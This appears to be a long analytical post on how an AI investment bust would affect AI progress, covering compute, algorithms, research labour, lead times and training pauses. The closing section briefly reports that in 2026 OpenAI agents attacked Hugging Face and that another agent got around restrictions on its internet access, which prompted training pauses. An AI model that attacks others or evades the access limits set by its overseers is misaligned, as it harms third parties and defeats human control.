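Other estimates differ in what they count and where. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) divides the worldwide capital spending of five large companies by American GDP, a measure it acknowledges is only approximate. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only AI-related investment in the United States. The asset manager Vanguard measures how much investment has risen since each boom began. Bloomberg Opinion's *The AI Spending Boom Is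 Massive But Not Unprecedented* cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who compares AI spending in 2025 with the peak years of earlier booms.

| Estimate | AI | Telecoms | Railways | What the AI figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | 3.63% | Just over 1% | 2.24% | Yearly average, 2025–2032 |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2.4% | 1.5% | – | Five companies, 2026 forecast |
| Kedrosky | 1.2% | 1% | 6% | Capital spending, 2025 |
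| Vanguard | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | 1.3 points | Increase since the start |
| Juniewicz | 0.8% | – | – | United States, early 2026 |

AI ranks first in Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison and last in Vanguard's. The choice of period matters most for railways, because they took decades to build. Americans spent an average of 2.24% of GDP a year on railways for 20 years, which adds up to 45% of one year's GDP. AI spending would average 3.63% a year for eight years, or 29% in total. AI would therefore take a larger share of GDP than railways in an average year, but less in total. In its peak year, railway spending reached 5–6% of GDP, which is higher than either average.

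The size of each boom also depends on how the industry is defined. Noahpinion cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who already puts AI above 6% of GDP by including chip-making equipment and energy. The dot-com boom also looks much bigger if it includes all information technology, not just telecoms. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, calculate that AI investment had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025, half the rise in IT investment during the 1990s.

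A boom's size is a poor guide to how much damage its bust will do. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The biggest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. Booms in Japanese property and Australian mining were more than five times as large as AI's.

### Chips are not railway lines

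Railway lines and fibre stayed useful for decades, even to those who bought them after the bust. AI chips earn well for only a few years. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre itself and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If the chips are worthless after five years, a buyer gets only the data centre and power infrastructure, which made up about a third of the original cost.

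But the progress that makes old chips lose value also makes them cheap to replace. If a dollar keeps buying 1.49 times as much computing each year, a new owner can restore the site's computing power after five years for about $0.8 billion, a seventh of the $5.6 billion the original equipment cost. This works only if chip makers keep improving their products during the bust.

The power connection may be the most valuable thing left, since a new one can take years to get. The building is less certain to stay useful. Older data centres supplied 5–10 kilowatts to each rack of computers, but AI racks now need 80–120. Another jump like that could make today's buildings expensive to adapt.

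Cheap computing after an AI bust would also not last as long as cheap bandwidth did, because fibre keeps its value longer than chips do, even if it lies unused for years. Researchers and small companies could benefit a great deal in the first few years if they still had money to rent the chips.

### The cases people remember

People usually compare AI with railways and the internet, which both succeeded in the end. These examples make busts look less harmful to technology than they may be. Some other technologies did not recover soon after a bust. Nobody found a second use for thousands of Lisp machines, and nuclear power did not become cheap and widespread after American utilities cancelled around 100 planned reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s.

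Aldasoro and his colleagues chose their cases by the size of the investment, so their sample has less of this bias. They found little evidence that investment booms raise economic growth in the following years, even when new technology drives them. But GDP growth is a very indirect measure of technical progress, and the internet kept improving while the economy grew slowly.

People who study busts tend to have the opposite bias and overlook booms that paid off. Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s, with real investment comparable to about $2 trillion in the modern United States. It was wildly speculative, and sceptics warned that the railways were financial failures. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that investors made money anyway.

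## How much would AI progress slow if spending stopped growing?

Engineers kept improving railways and computer chips after earlier investment booms ended. A bust may slow AI more, because developers have improved their models partly by spending several times as much on computing each year as the year before. How much progress slows depends on whether spending grows more slowly, stays flat or falls sharply.

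### Slower growth, flat spending and a sharp fall

Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year because training compute grows 5-fold, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a rate between Epoch AI's older and newer figures, spending has to grow 3.57-fold a year (5/1.4) to supply the rest of the growth in training compute. Spending here includes the cost of longer training runs.

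| What changes | Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Share of old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.57× | 1.4× | 3× | 15× | 100% |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.55× | 1.4× | 3× | 10.7× | 88% |
| Spending grows 50% a year | 1.5× | 1.4× | 3× | 6.3× | 68% |
| Flat spending | 1× | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 53% |
| Flat spending, slower algorithms | 1× | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.4× | 32% |
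| Spending halves, first year | 0.5× | 1.4× | 3× | 2.1× | 27% |

The last column compares logarithms. For flat spending, it is

*ln 4.2 / ln 15 = 1.435 / 2.708 = 53%.*

The second row doesn't require a bust, since Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their most economical length around 2027.

With flat spending, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 19 months instead of 10. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same calculation and predicts "continued immense growth in capabilities" even if AI investment stops rising as a share of the economy. If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, it would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14, slightly faster than the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

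The slow year in the last row happens only once. If spending then stays at half its old level, effective compute goes back to growing 4.2-fold a year, about six months behind where it would have been with flat spending. Spending on training would have to fall by 76% in one year to cancel that year's gains from better chips and algorithms. British railway building fell by about that much after 1848, but over three years.

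### Chips accumulate

The table treats spending as the yearly cost of training, but capital expenditure buys chips that add to those bought in earlier years. The world's stock of AI chips should be about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including 33 million added that year. If the industry spends the same amount in 2027 and gets 1.49 times as much computing per dollar, it will add another 49 million.

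| Spending on chips in 2027 | Stock at the end of 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth in sales continues | 136 million | 2.6× |
| Same as 2026 | 102 million | 1.9× |
| Half of 2026 | 78 million | 1.5× |
| 77% less than in 2026 | 64 million | 1.2× |

These figures don't account for chips wearing out, but the world would probably still have more computing power a year after even a severe bust. If capital expenditure stayed flat and AI developers kept their share of the chips, effective compute would grow 5.8-fold in the first year, or 65% of the old pace. Growth would then slow towards the rate at which chips improve.

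A bankruptcy doesn't reduce the stock of chips either, since a new owner can keep them running. But the bankrupt company stops ordering new ones, which affects the stock in later years.

### Would algorithms slow down too?

A bust would also make it harder to improve algorithms. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's newsletter argues that a burst bubble would stop the rapid growth in investment and probably in the number of people joining the field. Researchers would have less new computing power for experiments. Measured efficiency would rise more slowly, because most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes that save more compute in larger runs. The scenario's 1.7-fold rate is about half of threefold growth on a logarithmic scale.

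The result depends on what else changes:

| Assumption, with flat spending | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | Share of old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 50× | 14× | 67% |
| Algorithms improve 2-fold a year | 10× | 2.8× | 45% |
| Computing per dollar stops improving | 15× | 3× | 41% |
| Algorithms slow from 10-fold to 3.2-fold | 50× | 4.4× | 38% |
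| Algorithms slow from 3-fold to 1.7-fold, computing per dollar from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold | 15× | 2.0× | 26% |

The faster algorithms have been improving, the less AI progress depends on spending, provided that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without growing budgets. Most of the disagreement about a slowdown is about whether algorithms would keep improving that fast.

### Time horizons with less computing power

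Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they wouldn't. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power. The second part is the economists' equation for new ideas, with experimental compute in place of researchers. In the long run,

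*growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute,*

where growth is logarithmic and *r* is lower if experiments duplicate each other or new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments use fixed shares of a developer's compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving one halves the other.

They tested part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at every size, so differences in performance come mostly from compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a slope of 0.454. At that slope, ten times as much compute with unchanged methods gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the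 largest models, though less after a correction for how the developers had divided compute between model size and the amount of training text.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which its compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

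The delays could also be longer. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, each further increase in the time horizon takes more compute than the last, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

Flat spending would be a harsher shock than the one in their forecast. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, their formula leaves

*ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 21%*

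of the old pace, less than any scenario above. Adding researchers to the model softens the result. With their figures for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year, about 31% remains if hiring continues at that rate, but a company with a flat budget would probably hire less.

The slowdown would also be gradual. By their equation, the pace of algorithmic progress would fall halfway to its new, lower level in about seven months if experiments never duplicate each other, or in about 14 months if doubling the number of experiments multiplies progress by only 1.4.

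As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out, long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on the exact starting point. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours. Reaching one month of work, about 166 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. If the horizon currently doubles every four months and slows in proportion, the wait would be:

| Pace | Time to a one-month horizon |
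|---|---|
| Old trend | 14 months |
| 53% | 25 months |
| 32% | 42 months |
| 21% | 65 months |

Whitfill and colleagues estimated their trend when time horizons were doubling every seven months, so their dates are probably too late. The estimated delay is more informative, but the evidence for it is weak. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which doesn't prove that horizons depend so closely on compute. The controlled test uses only two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. They also assume that researchers, human or AI, can't speed up progress without more compute.

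### Can researchers replace computing power?

If a developer's supply of chips stopped growing but it doubled its research staff, the larger staff might plan experiments more carefully, run fewer useless ones and learn more from each. The new researchers might instead spend their time waiting for the same chips.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 10^σ times as much computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are *substitutes*, and a company short of one can use more of the other instead. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and a shortage of one makes the other much less useful. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing.

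Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research computing in FLOP, σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. But when they measured it in experiments near the scale of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

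The two results differ because a FLOP became much cheaper while a full-scale experiment became more expensive. In the scenario above, computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year but the largest run grows fivefold, so a run at the largest scale costs 3.57 times as much each year. Companies bought far more FLOP as the price fell, which looks as if they were replacing people with compute. But they also kept paying for full-scale experiments even as the price rose faster than wages, which looks as if people could not replace those experiments.

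Neither estimate is reliable. Both use just 27 observations, one per company and year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. The error doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this, because a fixed ratio means that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

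Even if the second estimate is right, a spending freeze might harm research less than that estimate suggests. Once the largest runs stop growing so fast, full-scale experiments stop needing more computing power. A developer that divides its computing power as before can still run as many of these experiments as it did the previous year, but it can't speed up research much by adding people.

Small experiments could also limit the slowdown. If a developer can predict the result of a full-scale run from one a thousandth of the size, it can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same chips. But this works badly for improvements whose benefit depends on scale, such as the switch to transformers.

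### Could AI systems do the research?

AI systems could add a lot of research labour without any hiring. But to offset flat spending in the scenario, algorithms would have to improve 10.7-fold a year (15/1.4) instead of 3-fold. That is 2.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and researchers would have to achieve it without their usual increase in computing power.

The AI companies report large effects on their own work. Most of these figures appear in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues:

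- Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

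All four are self-reported, and none of them measures how fast models improve. Employees can misjudge their own productivity, and more code isn't necessarily better code. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Even a real fourfold speedup in coding would make a researcher's whole job only 1.6 times as fast if coding takes half of their time.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more demanding question, which is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth at all in human labour or computing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The process accelerates by itself if

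*return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Assuming both triple each year, the return is 1. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when its developer multiplies training compute by 2.7, so each ECI point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding help had no clearly measurable benefit. If Opus 4.8 makes researchers four times as productive, each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If researchers are only twice as productive, the gain per point is about 4%.

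But the threshold is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve 10-fold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and each point needs to add only about 7%. The 9% would then be enough, but the 4% still would not. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

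AI doesn't have to reach that threshold to offset part of a spending freeze. Even a temporary gain in research speed would help, although Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why it might fade:

- AI may improve some parts of training and not others. If it eliminates the cost of a part that uses half the compute, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient.
- Some tasks have a ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its possible speed, the most anyone can gain is a factor of two.
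- New algorithms may need more training compute to be useful. In an extreme version of this idea, improvements stop helping once they outrun the available compute, and progress ends until someone buys more chips.

AI systems that do research also need chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, using more of them to run coding agents leaves fewer for running experiments and serving customers.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, argues that these objections are unconvincing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also models AI doing research, but it leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it can't settle the question. The best evidence would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that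 it would be expensive. They also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

For now, AI assistance would probably make up for only part of the progress lost to a spending freeze. To make up for all of it, a developer would need to more than double the pace of algorithmic progress without more chips, and the reported productivity gains all come from a period when its chip supply was growing rapidly.

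### Forecasts of a slowdown

Some forecasters expect growth in computing power to slow even without a bust. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will fund perhaps a tenfold expansion at a time, rather than a thousandfold one all at once, and see whether the resulting models make money before funding the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last because bigger projects need things that take longer to build.

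| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. A developer with $15 billion of computing that grows 2.2-fold a year would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could use a larger share of their chips for training.

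Growth in developers' budgets has not slowed so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year in late 2026 and OpenAI's 3-fold, both faster than 2.2-fold. Lead times may also be shorter than Epoch AI feared. It originally cited an expected date of 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but now expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth in frontier computing. But it came out in August, two months before investors began selling neoclouds' bonds.

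Growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has already slowed, though, from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster after 2024 than before. This is some evidence that AI progress can withstand slower growth in the industry's total computing power. But new sales still add to that total, and the leading developers' computing power grew faster than the industry's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so slower growth in the total may not affect them directly for a few more years.

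In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts that AI progress will see "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expects some remaining gains from larger models and a lot of new computing power to sustain progress until then, so fast progress in 2026 would not be evidence against his forecast. He also warns that benchmark scores reported without costs can hide a slowdown, because developers can raise scores by letting models think longer at ever greater expense.

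A commenter in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, expects the largest training systems to use only 2 gigawatts in 2028, while the 2022–2026 trend would require 5. With more building and better hardware, developers would reach the trend's 2028 level of computing power in 2030, two years late. After that, the commenter expects computing power for pre-training to grow little faster than chips improve, which is roughly what would happen if spending stayed flat.

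CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also doubts that better hardware and algorithms would fully make up for slower growth in computing. It expects researchers to turn to more specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without using record amounts of computing power. General-purpose models could then improve more slowly while AI remained very productive in particular fields.

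These forecasters expect growth to slow because projects take longer or because each improvement costs more than the last. Few of them consider a sudden bust, which would slow growth further.

### After a bust

Falling prices would help the developers that survive. If rents for AI chips halved, a developer with a fixed budget could use twice as much computing, which is worth about six months of progress at the flat-spending pace. But lower rents wouldn't add chips, so other users would have to give some up. Chip makers could also cut their prices. A 30% cut would give buyers 1.43 times as many chips for their money, about as much as a normal year of improvement.

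Lower prices would leave chip makers with less money to design the next generation of chips. If computing per dollar then improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, AI progress under flat spending would run at 47% of its old pace rather than 53%. This loss would recur every year, while a price cut helps only once.

Mergers could have a similar one-time benefit. Two equally large developers that combine their training budgets can do one run twice as large and no longer need to test the same ideas separately. But fewer companies would try unusual approaches, and a single bad decision would affect more of the field's computing power. Google and Meta would be most likely to survive on their own income, so the chips might be used for advertising and social media as well as AI research.

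Governments could rescue a single AI developer but would struggle to replace the whole industry's spending. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which a large state could afford if it regarded AI as a matter of national security. If the four largest hyperscalers halved their planned capital expenditure, replacing the lost spending would take about $365 billion a year. Public money would matter most if a government concentrated it on one project. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten lead times, because a government could pay for large projects up front without waiting for earlier ones to make a profit.

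Political opposition could work in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that local protests led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is about 12% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone, so the effect on total computing power has probably been small.

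### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also pause training when they have plenty of chips and money, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training of its most capable models that involved the use of tools. Such pauses delay training, but developers keep their chips and suppliers keep delivering more. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a complete stop of two weeks leaves a developer with only about 10% less of it than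 it would have had. The Epoch Capabilities Index still reached a new record in November, so the pauses did not visibly slow the frontier as a whole. A pause that lasted a year or more, or that all developers joined, would have a much larger effect, even if investors were still willing to pay.
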